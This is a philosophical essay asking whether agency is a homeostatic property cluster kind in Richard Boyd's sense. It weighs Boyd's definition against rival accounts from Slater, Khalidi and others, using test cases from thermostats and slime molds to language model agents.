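# Agency as a Homeostatic Property Cluster Kind

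## What would it mean for agency to be a natural kind?

In the general philosophical sense, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is that capacity or its exercise. People are agents and rocks are not, but philosophers and biologists disagree about many of the cases in between, partly because they mean different things by the word. One proposal is to stop looking for a definition and treat agents as a natural kind, a category that supports explanation and prediction because it matches causal structure in the world. Some philosophers hold that agents form a homeostatic property cluster (HPC) kind. The philosopher Richard Boyd developed the idea of HPC kinds, with biological species as his main example. On his account, such a kind involves a set of properties that tend to occur together, plus whatever causes them to do so, and no single property is strictly required for membership.

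### What natural kinds are for

A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of gold knows roughly the temperature at which any other pure sample will melt. The same goes for gold's density and how well it conducts electricity. By contrast, the class of things that weigh under a kilo includes both sparrows and teaspoons, and research on sparrows won't teach anyone about teaspoons. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, makes the point with the class of round and green things, which includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. They share only the two features that put them in the class.

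Sharing a property is not enough to make a group of things a natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives white things and things with a mass of 1 kg as examples of groups that share a property but don't form a kind. Weight does support some predictions, such as that anything under a kilo will fail to balance a kilo on a scale. But that prediction follows from the weight alone, and the laws of physics about mass don't require a special class of light objects. Gold, by contrast, has many properties that occur together, so someone who finds a few of them can infer the rest. Philosophers call a property or generalization projectible when people can reliably extend it from observed cases to new ones in this way.

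The word "natural" is a little misleading, because members of a natural kind can be manufactured. Vitamin C made in a factory is still vitamin C, and Khalidi reports that many philosophers count some kinds of artifacts, such as hand axes and canoes, as natural kinds. So a machine isn't excluded from a natural kind merely because engineers built it.

The traditional explanation for why some classes come with such packages is that each natural kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for membership. The essence of gold is its atomic number. All and only atoms with 79 protons are gold, and the same atomic structure explains gold's melting point. Appearance matters much less. Saul Kripke argued that if the yellow of gold turned out to be an optical illusion, people would conclude that they had been wrong about its color, not that there was no gold.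 He also argued that a substance that looked just like gold but had a different atomic number would not be gold. Essences of this type also separate kinds sharply, since no atom has a number of protons between chlorine's 17 and argon's 18.

### Why species resist essences

From Aristotle onward, philosophers treated species as model examples of kinds with essences, but evolutionary biology has made this view hard to defend. The essence of a species would have to be a trait that every member has throughout the species' existence and that no other organism ever has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* explains that such a trait is possible but unlikely. Mutation, recombination and random drift can all remove a trait from some future member, and a single exception shows that the trait was never essential. A trait is also unlikely to stay unique to one species, because related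 species inherit similar genes and developmental programs from their common ancestors, and more distant species can evolve similar traits under similar pressures, as primates and pandas did with opposable thumbs.

Essentialism about species also has difficulty with boundaries. David Hull pointed out in 1965 that most species form slowly, which leaves no principled place to draw a line between one species and the next. An essentialist might still explain variation within a species as the result of interference. On this view, every dog has the canine essence, and a puppy born with three legs is one whose development was disrupted. Elliott Sober replied in 1980 that geneticists already explain such variation by gene frequencies and the evolutionary forces that change them, so the explanation doesn't need an essence.

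Yet species support predictions. Anyone who learns that Lizzy is a dog can predict, much better than chance, that Lizzy has four legs. Some philosophers conclude that a species is one large scattered individual, with organisms as its parts. Boyd concluded instead that the theory of kinds was too strict, and philosophers have applied his conclusion to agency.

The comparison with species is limited because biologists usually assign organisms to species by ancestry. A catlike animal that evolved on a distant planet would not be a cat, but few people would say an alien's ancestry prevents it from being an agent. If agents form a kind, it will be less like a species and more like males or tree nesters, two groups mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Biologists recognize these as kinds although they include members of many species.

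### Demanding and undemanding accounts of agency

*An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (Ferrero 2022) begins with a distinction most people draw easily, between things that merely happen and things that somebody does. If a gust of wind knocks a man down and he then gets up, getting up is his doing and falling is not, but it is surprisingly hard to say why.

The standard conception, which goes back to G. E. M. Anscombe and Donald Davidson, explains agency in terms of intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* illustrates it with someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. She didn't intend to alert the burglar, but it is still something she did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light." Most philosophers who accept this conception add a causal theory, on which an event is an intentional action if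 the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way and make sense of it from her point of view. The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, which is not an action even though his mental state caused it.

If agency requires beliefs and desires, Davidson's view that these require language would make humans the only agents. Other philosophers allow that some animals have beliefs and desires, but even their accounts are of little help with organisms that plausibly have no beliefs. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) attributes this difficulty to philosophers taking human intentional action as their model, and then finding it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

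Other theorists start with minimal agency, the simplest form of goal-directed activity that they count as agency. In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed that an agent is a unified entity, distinct from its environment, that does something by itself according to a goal or norm. It regulates its exchanges with the environment, and its most basic goal is to go on existing. The proposal therefore requires self-maintenance, which is activity by which a system maintains the conditions of its own existence. A bacterium does this through its metabolism and needs no mental representation of the goal. Artificial systems don't count as agents on this account because they have no metabolism.

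Both camps accept goal-directedness, which means reaching an end state from varied starting points and despite disturbances. But a marble in a bowl also fits this description, since it settles at the bottom wherever it starts and returns there after a nudge. Ferrero suspects that physical systems that merely tend toward an equilibrium should not count as purposive, but he leaves open how to exclude them. Perhaps a better description of outward behavior would exclude them, or perhaps a genuine agent must represent its goal internally.

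Some biologists doubt that the undemanding notion of agency is useful. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) reject the idea that all organisms have a capacity for self-determining activity that physiological mechanisms and natural selection don't explain. They consider the idea theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. Their targets include work co-authored by the biologist Sonia Sultan, who responds in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that agency as she understands it involves only physical processes and no conscious desire, and that its presence across living things is a testable hypothesis.

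If agents are a natural kind, the question of what agency is resembles the question of what gold is, in that people could use the word competently for centuries without knowing the answer. Choosing different words might therefore not settle the dispute between the two sides. Sims argued for a similar view in 2019 and concluded that philosophers should not try to analyze the concept of an agent from the armchair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* reply that the causal theory need not be a theory of what the word means. It can be an account of one central kind of agency, the intentional kind, which philosophers can revise as evidence comes in. That reply is fair, but it leaves open whether intentional agency and the simpler sort have enough in common to form a single kind.

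### Seven test cases

Seven cases cover most of the disputed ground, and each will come up again.

| Case | What it does | Why it is a useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating to keep it near a set point | It corrects errors, but it has one response and people chose its goal |
| Bacterium | Swims toward nutrients and keeps itself alive through metabolism | It maintains itself without a nervous system |
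| Slime mold | Finds a short route through a maze to food, and another route if someone cuts the first | It solves problems flexibly without a brain |
| Dog | Chases a ball, gets around obstacles, learns | It may have reasons for what it does, but it cannot offer them as a justification |
| Human | Makes long-term plans, gives and asks for reasons | It is the case that nearly everyone accepts |
| Chess program | Searches for winning moves against whatever the opponent plays | It pursues a goal very effectively in one small domain and does nothing to keep itself in existence |
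| Language model agent | Carries out tasks that people set in ordinary language | It produces plans and reasons in words, and has no metabolism |

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and a language model agent runs such a model in a loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a system that takes a task, reasons, calls tools, observes the results and updates its state until it finishes or reaches a limit. Developers often train the model further for this work. According to *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), they have it imitate demonstrations from people or stronger models, or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward.

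For Davidson, only one of the seven is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues would count the bacterium, the dog, the human and presumably the slime mold, but none of the machines. Computer scientists often use "agent" for anything that senses its surroundings and changes its behavior in response, which includes all seven.

### Three claims in one

The thesis that agency is a cluster kind combines three claims:

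- The clustering claim: the properties of agency tend to occur together.
- The binding claim: something causes them to occur together.
- The grading claim: a thing can belong to the kind to a greater or lesser degree, which is what philosophers call graded membership.

A kind's properties may cluster, something may explain why they cluster, and membership in the kind may come in degrees. Each of these claims needs its own argument, because a kind can satisfy some of them and not others. The properties of a chemical element cluster, and the laws of physics explain why, but an atom is either chlorine or not. Heaviness comes in degrees, but hardly any other properties cluster with it.

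The first claim is that the properties associated with agency cluster, meaning that a thing with several of them is more likely than chance to have others. Plausible members of the cluster include goal-directedness, learning, self-maintenance, planning and responsiveness to reasons. The claim would be false if these properties occurred independently, in which case knowing that a system could learn and plan would not help predict whether it also maintained itself.

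Correlations that follow from the meanings of words don't show that agency is a natural kind. Anything that plans has a goal, for example, because a plan is a plan for reaching one. Tests for agency can also be circular. Khalidi describes how psychologists can make this mistake with intelligence. If they define intelligence as whatever an IQ test measures, they can't ask whether the test measures it correctly. Similarly, a researcher who identifies agents by their flexible pursuit of goals has to find some further property that the agents share.

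The philosopher Elijah Millgram would deny the clustering claim. *Nature, Agency, and the Nature of Agency* discusses his "pluralism about action," on which "agent" is a family resemblance concept, as Wittgenstein thought "game" was. Games have no single feature in common. The cluster view doesn't require a universal feature either, but it does imply that knowing something is an agent helps us predict its other features. If we know only that something is a game, we can predict very little about whether it involves a ball, an opponent or a winner. If "agent" is like "game," agents are too mixed a group to generalize about.

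The binding claim could fail even if the properties do cluster. The pattern might be a coincidence in the cases people have studied. It might also result from how people use the word. If they only call something an agent when it reminds them of a person, the things they call agents will resemble one another. Or the clustering might have several unrelated causes. Jade is the standard example of this problem, because the name covers two distinct minerals. Suppose that metabolism and natural selection explain why the properties go together in bacteria and dogs, while training on human text explains it in language model agents. It would then be unclear whether bacteria and language model agents belong to one kind or two.

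The answer depends on when two binding mechanisms, the causes that make a cluster's properties occur together, count as the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on natural kinds reports Carl Craver's worry that convention partly decides such questions. It also describes how to avoid them by adopting Matthew Slater's view that what matters is how stable a cluster is, whatever makes it stable. Someone who agrees with Slater could give up the binding claim and still call agency a natural kind, though no longer an HPC kind in Boyd's sense.

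The remaining claim is that agency comes in degrees. This would be false if agency had a boundary like the one between chlorine and argon, set by a property that all agents have, that nothing else has, and that does not come in degrees. Internal representation of a goal could be such a property, if it turns out to be all or nothing. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, interviewed by Quanta Magazine, thinks that agency is not all or nothing. Ferrero treats the matter as open. Complex agents may have the powers of simple ones plus some extra, or the extra powers may transform the simpler ones, in which case human and bacterial agency would be different species of one genus.

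To defend the claim that agency comes in degrees, someone has to show that membership in the kind varies, not just ability. A dog can be worse at planning than a human without being less of an agent, just as one glass of water can be hotter than another without being more water-like in kind. Graded membership also differs from borderline membership, where no fact settles whether something belongs to the kind. A slime mold, for example, might definitely be an agent to a low degree, or there might be no fact about whether it is an agent at all.

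## How can a cluster of properties define a kind?

If a species has no essence, it can't be defined by a list of features that every member must have. Richard Boyd set out a different sort of definition in his 1999 essay "Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa." Several of its eleven clauses qualify one another, so this section explains them in groups, using the gray wolf as an example.

### Boyd's definition

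Wolves tend to have thick coats and strong jaws, live in packs, hunt large prey and howl. Boyd's definition begins with a family of properties like these, which occur together in many cases but not all. A wolf that has lost a leg or lives alone is still a wolf. The properties must occur together contingently, and not because of what the words mean. For example, nothing in the meaning of "howls" implies a thick coat.

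The pattern typically also needs a cause. In some clusters, having some of the properties makes the others more likely. Living in packs helps wolves bring down animals much larger than themselves, and a large kill can feed a whole pack. In other clusters, underlying mechanisms keep the properties together. For species, Boyd lists interbreeding within populations and isolation from other species, shared selection pressures, genes that have evolved to work together, and limits on how organisms can develop. A cluster can have both sorts of cause. Later writers usually mention only the mechanisms. As de Canson (2026) notes in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, this makes the account narrower than Boyd's. Some well-known objections apply only to the narrower version.

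Boyd also requires that the properties and their causes jointly produce effects of theoretical or practical importance. For example, wolves can reduce the number of deer in a valley because they are strong, hunt together and range widely.

Boyd calls the cluster, together with the causes behind it, the natural definition of the kind. Finding out which properties and mechanisms belong in it takes research, often difficult research, and can't be done by reflecting on the word "wolf." For example, biologists used to think that wolves in a pack constantly fight for rank, largely because they had studied unrelated wolves in captivity. They later found that wild packs are mostly families led by the parents. This discovery corrected the list of typical wolf properties, but the word "wolf" still referred to the same kind.

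Some animals have only part of the cluster. In eastern North America many wild canids descend from both wolves and coyotes and have traits of each. Further research may settle some of these cases by showing which traits and mechanisms matter most. But Boyd holds that in many cases even someone with all the relevant facts and all the true theories would have no rational grounds for choosing between yes and no in answer to "Is this a wolf?"

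Zoologists could eliminate most such cases by stipulating, for example, that a wolf is any canid with at least 80 percent wolf ancestry. Boyd replies that this sharper term would pick out a less natural kind. An animal with 79 percent wolf ancestry and one with 81 percent would fall on opposite sides of the line, although the difference explains nothing about how either behaves. So he doesn't regard the vagueness of "wolf" as a defect that better science would remove.

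The last part of the definition allows the cluster to change. Boyd identifies a cluster as people identify a historical process, not by a fixed list of properties. If wolves' coats grow paler over the next ten thousand years, the typical properties of wolves will change, but wolves need not become a new kind.

Males and females of a species can differ greatly, which is a problem for any theory that relies on similarity. Peacocks, for example, have long, colorful trains that peahens lack. Ereshefsky and Matthen argue in *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History* that Boyd's approach can't properly account for such stable variety. They would start instead from the distribution of traits across a population and explain it by selection, ancestry and other evolutionary factors. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* defends the cluster theory by redefining co-occurrence in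 terms of information. A definition of this type could connect properties that no single bird has all of, provided some of them help predict others. Agents are at least as varied as peafowl, so a defender of agency as a cluster kind may need a similar refinement.

### Why categories have to fit causes

Boyd wanted his theory to help explain why induction works. In his example, a chemist heats several sodium salts in a flame, sees the flame turn yellow each time, and concludes that sodium salts in general turn flames yellow. She is right because heated sodium atoms emit yellow light whatever else the salt contains. But she could draw this conclusion only because she already had the category "sodium salt," which groups together things that share this cause. Someone who sorted chemicals by appearance might have grouped table salt with potassium chloride, which is also a white crystal but turns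 a flame lilac.

Boyd calls this fit between categories and causes accommodation. His accommodation thesis is that a theory of natural kinds should explain how classifications help people find projectible generalizations, and that classifications do this by matching the causal structure of the world. Boyd thus draws a conclusion about what exists from a fact about how people learn. Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, defends this inference. He thinks philosophers should identify which kinds exist by looking at which categories are central to successful inquiry, since they have no better guide.

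The causes a category needs to fit depend on what people want to infer. An ecologist who predicts deer numbers may do well to group wolves with cougars as large predators, but that grouping would be useless to a geneticist who studies inherited disease in wolves. Boyd concludes that a kind is natural relative to a "disciplinary matrix," roughly a field with its own questions and methods. The ecologist chooses what to predict, but whether "large predator" helps her predict it depends on how the world is, so she can't make a category natural just by taking an interest in it.

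Whether agency is a natural kind therefore depends on which inferences the category should support. "Agent" might be a good category for predicting how a system will respond to obstacles but a poor one for predicting what the system is made of.

In Boyd's theory, "homeostatic" describes the clustering of properties, and he says that the description is often metaphorical. It means that something tends to keep the properties together, so things more often have most of them than a random mixture. Physiologists use the word for processes by which a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar within limits. Members of an HPC kind don't have to regulate anything, so a type of rock could be an HPC kind.

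Some systematists, the biologists who classify organisms, took the word "homeostatic" to imply that an HPC kind could not evolve. *Homology* answers them by treating stability and change as two aspects of the same kind. The word can cause similar confusion about agency. A bacterium keeps its internal chemistry steady, which is homeostasis in the physiologist's sense, but this is not evidence that agents form a *homeostatic property cluster*. A chess program's lack of metabolism also does not exclude it from such a cluster. Self-maintenance might be an important member of the cluster, or part of what holds its properties together, but that needs a separate argument.

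### Can a cluster be stable without a mechanism?

Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, thinks Boyd's followers put too much emphasis on mechanisms. He argues that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a cluster useful for prediction.

To show that having a mechanism isn't enough to keep a cluster together, he describes the thermostat in his guest room. It is a clear example of a homeostatic mechanism, but it keeps the room comfortable only while it has power, which bad wiring can interrupt. He could build a robot to switch the thermostat back on whenever it fails, but then the temperature would depend on the robot's reliability, and he might need another robot to watch that one. To know that a cluster will last, we need to know that its mechanism is stable, not only that it exists.

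Slater could show that a mechanism isn't necessary by pointing to elementary particles. Electrons all have the same charge, mass and spin, apparently as a matter of basic law, with no mechanism at work. This isn't a problem for someone who thinks that only some natural kinds are HPC kinds. Slater's biological cases are more of a challenge, because the theory was supposed to work best for species and larger biological groups.

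*Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* are two species of fruit fly so similar that biologists at first thought them physically identical, yet they are reproductively isolated. If the whole genus *Drosophila* is a natural kind, interbreeding can't explain what its members have in common. Much of the resemblance comes from shared ancestry, and Slater doubts that this counts as homeostasis, because nothing pulls the flies back when they drift apart. They just haven't drifted very far, much as a moving object keeps moving until something disturbs it. An opponent might say that reproduction is the mechanism, since it copies traits from parent to offspring. But reproduction also allows enough variation for species to evolve. Slater objects that it would then count as a stabilizing mechanism only when nothing disrupted the cluster, which makes the claim trivial.

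He also describes a bird species in which small and large beaks are both more useful than medium ones. Natural selection is therefore dividing the population and may eventually split it into two species. Even so, an ecologist interested in the next few decades can generalize about these birds as reliably as about any others.

These cases count most heavily against the narrow version of Boyd's view, on which an underlying mechanism always maintains the cluster. They count less against what he wrote, since he required such a mechanism only "typically" and allowed the properties to favor one another. For instance, a fly's wings, muscles and nerves have evolved to work together, so a change in one may harm the fly unless the others change too. Slater doesn't regard his own arguments as decisive either.

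His alternative is to require stability and leave open what produces it. The properties must reliably occur together, but individual members needn't keep them. He imagines five friends who form a clique. If you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably nearby, even if they all leave five minutes later. Suppose a kind has the properties P, Q, R, S and T. The cluster has "cliquish stability" if, for many of the smaller groups within it, such as P, Q and R, a thing that has the smaller group probably has all five. This must also remain true under a range of "what if" suppositions that are consistent with the laws of nature and with the correlations themselves, and relevant to the field in question.

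Slater borrows an example of such relevance from the philosopher Marc Lange. Anthropologists believed that people of entirely Native American ancestry all have type O or type A blood, because the small band who crossed from Siberia happened to lack the gene variant for type B. The rule might have been false if the weather had been slightly different twelve thousand years ago. An emergency room doctor can ignore that possibility because it doesn't affect what she could do for a patient. Valero goes further in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds* and equates how natural a kind is with how projectible it is.

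De Canson defends mechanisms, but only for diseases and on the assumption that diseases are natural kinds. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells attack myelin, the insulation around nerve fibers. The damage disrupts signals between nerve cells and explains why patients lose vision, why lesions appear on their scans, and why drugs that suppress the immune system often help. De Canson points out that when medical researchers find symptoms that occur together, they assume a mechanism is responsible and look for it.

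Some conditions, such as low iron and broken bones, seem to consist of a state and not a mechanism. De Canson replies that slightly low iron often has no symptoms and isn't a disease. Iron deficiency anemia is a disease, and it has a mechanism, in which a shortage of iron reduces hemoglobin and deprives tissues of oxygen. Doctors call a broken bone an injury. These replies are persuasive for medicine, where researchers already have a fairly settled list of diseases and a separate word for injuries. Agency has no such list, so a philosopher who excluded every agent without the right mechanism would risk assuming what the argument was supposed to prove.

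### Where does one mechanism end and another begin?

In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), Craver worries that convention partly decides when two mechanisms count as the same, which mechanisms define kinds, and where one mechanism ends and the next begins. If he is right, people who disagree about which kinds exist can't always settle the matter by looking at mechanisms, even if every kind needs one, because their interests will already have affected how they divide the mechanisms up.

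The HPC view also faces a threat of regress. On this view, liver cells in two people are of the same kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains their properties. But each person's liver has its own mechanism, so calling the two mechanisms the same kind requires an account of kinds of mechanism. If that account appeals to further mechanisms, the same question arises about them.

De Canson accepts the part of the charge that says interests can decide between broader and narrower groupings, but denies that this makes every grouping a kind. In one form of multiple sclerosis, the body repairs some of the damaged myelin and patients partly recover between attacks. In another form, there is no repair. Whether these are two diseases or two forms of one depends on how much detail a researcher includes in the mechanism, and doctors switch between the two descriptions as it suits them. But no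 choice of detail yields a single mechanism that underlies both multiple sclerosis and heart disease and nothing else.

This seems the right response to the worry about convention, though it doesn't stop the regress. Craver himself still appealed to mechanisms in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011), where he argued with Kenneth Kendler and Peter Zachar that psychiatric disorders are fuzzy kinds with an objective basis in networks of mechanisms that reinforce one another.

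Slater's account, which replaces mechanisms with stability, also leaves a role for human interests. He lets each field decide how many properties a cluster needs, how tightly they must go together, and which "what if" suppositions count. He accepts that a cluster may therefore be a natural kind for one field and not for another. Whether a cluster meets a field's standard, however, is not up to the scientists who set it.

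### Copies and causes

Khalidi imagines a factory that makes identical plastic widgets because a capricious billionaire wants them. Each widget weighs exactly 1 kg, is 10 cm long, and shares many other properties with the rest. Nobody needs the widgets, and they do nothing. Khalidi denies that they form a natural kind, because none of their shared properties causes any of the others.

Slater's account appears to count the widgets as a kind. Anyone who finds an object with a few of the features can predict the rest, and the prediction is robust as long as the factory keeps to its blueprint. Slater could reply that no science has a use for widgets, but that reply depends on what scientists do, whereas Khalidi can exclude widgets because of a fact about the widgets themselves. Boyd can also exclude them, because he requires the combination of properties to have important effects.

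On Khalidi's own account, a natural kind has core properties that cause many derivative ones. The core properties of gold are its atomic number and a narrow range of mass numbers. The range is narrow because only some combinations of protons and neutrons make a stable nucleus. These core properties cause other properties of the atom, such as its radius. When very many atoms come together under suitable conditions, they cause the metal's color, density and melting point. Khalidi draws these causal relations as a network, with arrows from causes to effects. A natural kind corresponds to a highly connected node, which is a property or combination of properties with many arrows leading from it.

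The network doesn't need a mechanism to maintain it or feedback to restore it. Khalidi describes the resulting account as very similar to Boyd's, minus the mechanism and the homeostasis. It is even closer to Boyd's idea that some properties in a cluster favor others.

On this account, how natural a kind is depends on how strict its causal links are and how many it has. Electrons have few properties beyond their charge, mass and spin, but the links are very strict. Tigers have many typical properties, but the links are looser, since many circumstances can prevent a tiger from hunting. Kinds can also be distinct even if their boundaries are fuzzy. Khalidi borrows a comparison from the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who observed that the forests on two hills are still distinct when a few trees are scattered across the plain between them.

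Unlike the widgets, some categories produced by copying aren't empty. Doctors resemble one another partly because medical schools teach similar skills, but schools keep teaching those skills because they help patients, so copying is one part of a larger causal process. A copied cluster is suspect only when nothing beyond the copying connects its properties.

### Snapshots and trajectories

Body mass index, which relates weight to height, varies continuously across a population, so any line between healthy and unhealthy values looks arbitrary. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, suggest that the variation may look smooth partly because we are viewing it at a single moment. Severely obese and severely undernourished people have metabolic states that strongly resist change. Some people in the middle may be moving toward one of these extremes, but a graph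 of everyone's present weight and height would not show this.

Serpico and Guala therefore propose that some kinds consist of things that follow the same trajectory. They call these kinds "homeorhetic," from a Greek word meaning "similar flow." Such a kind begins where the development of a complex system branches into different paths. After that point, disturbances don't easily push a system from one path to another.

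They illustrate this with Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin's theory of agrarian states. As the population of such a state grows, it produces a larger surplus, and spending by the government and the elite grows with it. Eventually the surplus shrinks. States that have looked much alike until then can diverge. Some collapse, others go through long internal conflicts, and others conquer new territory, which postpones the crisis.

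Serpico and Guala call Boyd's theory static. This is a little unfair, because Boyd allows a cluster to change over time, but he was writing about change in the kind, while they are interested in what happens to its members. They also accept that some important scientific categories are continuous, so their account supplements the cluster theory rather than replacing it.

### What each version would require of agency

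| Version | What would have to be true of agents | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd's full definition | Properties such as learning, planning and goal-directedness often occur together, because they favor one another or because a mechanism maintains them, and the combination has important effects | They occur together only by coincidence, or because of how people use the word "agent" |
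| Mechanism required | One type of mechanism produces these properties in all the clear cases | Different agents depend on mechanisms that have nothing distinctive in common |
| Stability only | A system with some of the properties probably has the others, across all the changes that matter to the field | The correlations break down under those changes |
| Causal network | A few core properties of agents cause many others | Interventions on the supposed core leave the other properties as they were |
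| Shared trajectory | Systems that become agents branch off from other systems as they develop or evolve, and tend to stay on that path | There are no branching points, or small disturbances send systems back and forth |

The versions also call for different research. Suppose that everything known to plan can also learn. On Slater's account, researchers would next check whether the pattern would survive relevant changes of circumstance. On Khalidi's, they could prevent a system from learning and see whether its planning gets worse. If it doesn't, and interfering with the system's other properties has no effect on the rest either, the system may be more like a widget than a piece of gold. To test for a shared trajectory, researchers would have to follow systems over time, because two that behave alike today might respond very differently to damage or further training.

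The requirement of a mechanism is the hardest for the thesis to meet, because natural selection shaped dogs, while training shaped language model agents. Described abstractly enough, the two processes are the same, since both retain what works. De Canson's discussion of multiple sclerosis suggests that there may be nothing wrong with choosing the more abstract description. But natural selection also produced eggshells and tree bark, which aren't agents, so a shared binding mechanism would have to be more specific than retaining what works.

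Slater's requirements are the weakest, since he doesn't require anyone to know why the properties of agency go together. But without that knowledge, stability in familiar cases is a poor guide to unfamiliar ones. Slater grants that finding a mechanism may be an important part of learning whether a cluster is stable. A doctor who knows why the blood-type rule holds also knows not to apply it to a patient with European ancestors. But someone who knows only that the properties of agency go together in animals can't tell whether they will go together in a machine.

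## Why think that agents form such a cluster?

Andrew Sims and Oisín Deery have done the most to defend the idea that agents form an HPC kind. Sims argued in 2019 from the way people first come to recognize agents, and Deery, in *Free actions as a natural kind* (2021), built an argument about free will on the view that agents are a natural kind. They make a good case that people have to discover what agency is, but they do much less to show that there is a cluster to discover. Neither examined many different systems to check whether the properties of agency occur together in them, which would be one way to find out.

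### Recognizing agents before defining them

Children treat people differently from furniture long before they can explain what an agent is. Sims attributes this to an automatic, unconscious mechanism, which he argues depends on a simple early concept of an agent.

Sims relies on work by Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly, who were trying to explain a puzzle about false beliefs. In a typical false-belief test, a child watches a woman put a toy in a box and leave the room, then watches someone else move the toy to a basket. The child passes by realizing that the woman will look in the box. As Apperly and Butterfill note in a 2009 abstract on PhilArchive, children fail the critical tests before three or four years old, yet infants apparently pass some versions at 13 or 15 months.

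Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, suggested that someone could track other people's beliefs, within limits, without having the idea of a belief. An infant could keep track of which objects are in an agent's "field," roughly the things the agent can see or reach, and where the agent last came across each one. If a woman last came across a toy in a box, the infant would expect her to go to the box.

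An infant who does this must already be separating things that have fields from things that don't. Sims points out that agents, unlike mere objects, can have fields. But the infant has no definition of an agent to sort by, so Sims concludes that the early concept refers directly, picking out agents without relying on a description of what they are.

Sims then argues that the adult concept keeps the reference of the infant's, by ruling out two other ways the concepts could be related. He suggests that one system in a person's mind can take over a concept's reference from another, much as someone who has never seen Mars can still talk about it because other people pass the name on.

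If both steps are right, the adult concept doesn't contain a definition of agency, and philosophers should look to the relevant sciences to learn what agency is. This would change how they argue about the causal theory of action, which worries many of them because of cases like Davidson's climber, whose nervousness loosens his grip. Sims thinks such cases count only against a theory of what "action" means. Similarly, a chemist wouldn't give up a theory of gold over people's intuitions about an imaginary lump of metal.

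The psychology is open to challenge. Butterfill and Apperly hold that infants can attribute a goal to someone without relating it to any other mental state. *Flexible Goal Attribution* argues that infants attribute goals more flexibly than this account allows. Butterfill and Apperly replied in 2016 that their view is compatible with mindreading becoming more sophisticated as children develop. If the critics are right, infants may start with a richer idea of an agent than Sims supposes, perhaps "a thing with goals and beliefs." His case would then be weaker, but his conclusion could still be true. People can associate a description with a concept without the description fixing what the concept refers to, as they associate yellow with gold.

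Sims also has some independent support. In *The essence of mentalistic agents*, Nichols (2017) used learning theory to help explain why people don't tie the concept of an agent with a mind to any particular traits. He thinks they "essentialize" it, meaning they assume that such agents share some underlying nature. That fits Sims's account of the concept, but it isn't evidence that the underlying nature exists, because people assumed the same about species.

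### The triangles and the disc

The best-known evidence that people readily recognize agents also shows that they see agents where there are none. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a stop-motion film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door.

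They showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women and asked the 34 women in one group simply to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, who escapes into a room. Even the student who otherwise described the film in geometric terms wrote near the end that "he" moved rapidly inside the rectangle and, "finding no opening," broke through its sides.

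Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, and asked them questions. The answers agreed closely. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. The remaining 44 women saw the film in reverse. All but two described human actions, but their stories varied much more.

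Only the first group's reports are good evidence that people see agents spontaneously, since the experimenters had told the other participants to treat the shapes as people. Still, 33 out of 34 is a striking result. It is unclear how little it takes to produce the effect, because nobody watched a comparison film in which the shapes moved at random.

No one took the door for an agent. Heider and Simmel thought this was because the door moves only when something is touching it, whereas the triangles and the disc also move on their own. They thought viewers would have seen the door push the large triangle if the door had moved by itself and the triangle never had. Self-started movement is a useful sign of an agent, but experimenters can fake it with cardboard shapes.

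This looks like a problem for Sims, because if people apply the concept of an agent to cardboard triangles, the concept may refer to anything that moves in the right way. Sims replies that the mechanism may have evolved to attribute agency too often, and that the cases it gets right can still determine what the concept refers to. Similarly, prospectors who mistook pyrite for gold still used a word that referred to gold. Sims adds that even the reaction to the film is reliable in a derivative sense, because an agent produced the film. This reply helps less, because the viewers attributed agency to the triangles, not to Heider and Simmel, who made the film.

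### Robot cats

A thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1962 illustrates the idea that correct cases fix what a word refers to. Suppose scientists discover that the creatures people call cats have always been robots controlled by Martians. If "cat" refers only to things that fit people's concept of a cat, and the concept includes being an animal, then there are no cats. Putnam thought people should conclude instead that cats exist and are robots.

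In *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, McCormick (2022) explains the reasoning with her own cats, Butters and Coco. On Putnam's view, a cat is anything of the same kind as the clear examples, whatever those turn out to be. If Butters, Coco and the rest are all robots of the same kind, people were wrong about what cats are but right that cats exist.

The same could hold for agents. Suppose neuroscientists found that nobody has ever had intentions as philosophers describe them, and that a quite different brain process produces people's behavior. A philosopher who defines agents as beings that act on intentions would have to conclude that there are no agents. On Putnam's approach, people would still be agents, but agency would turn out to differ from what philosophers expected.

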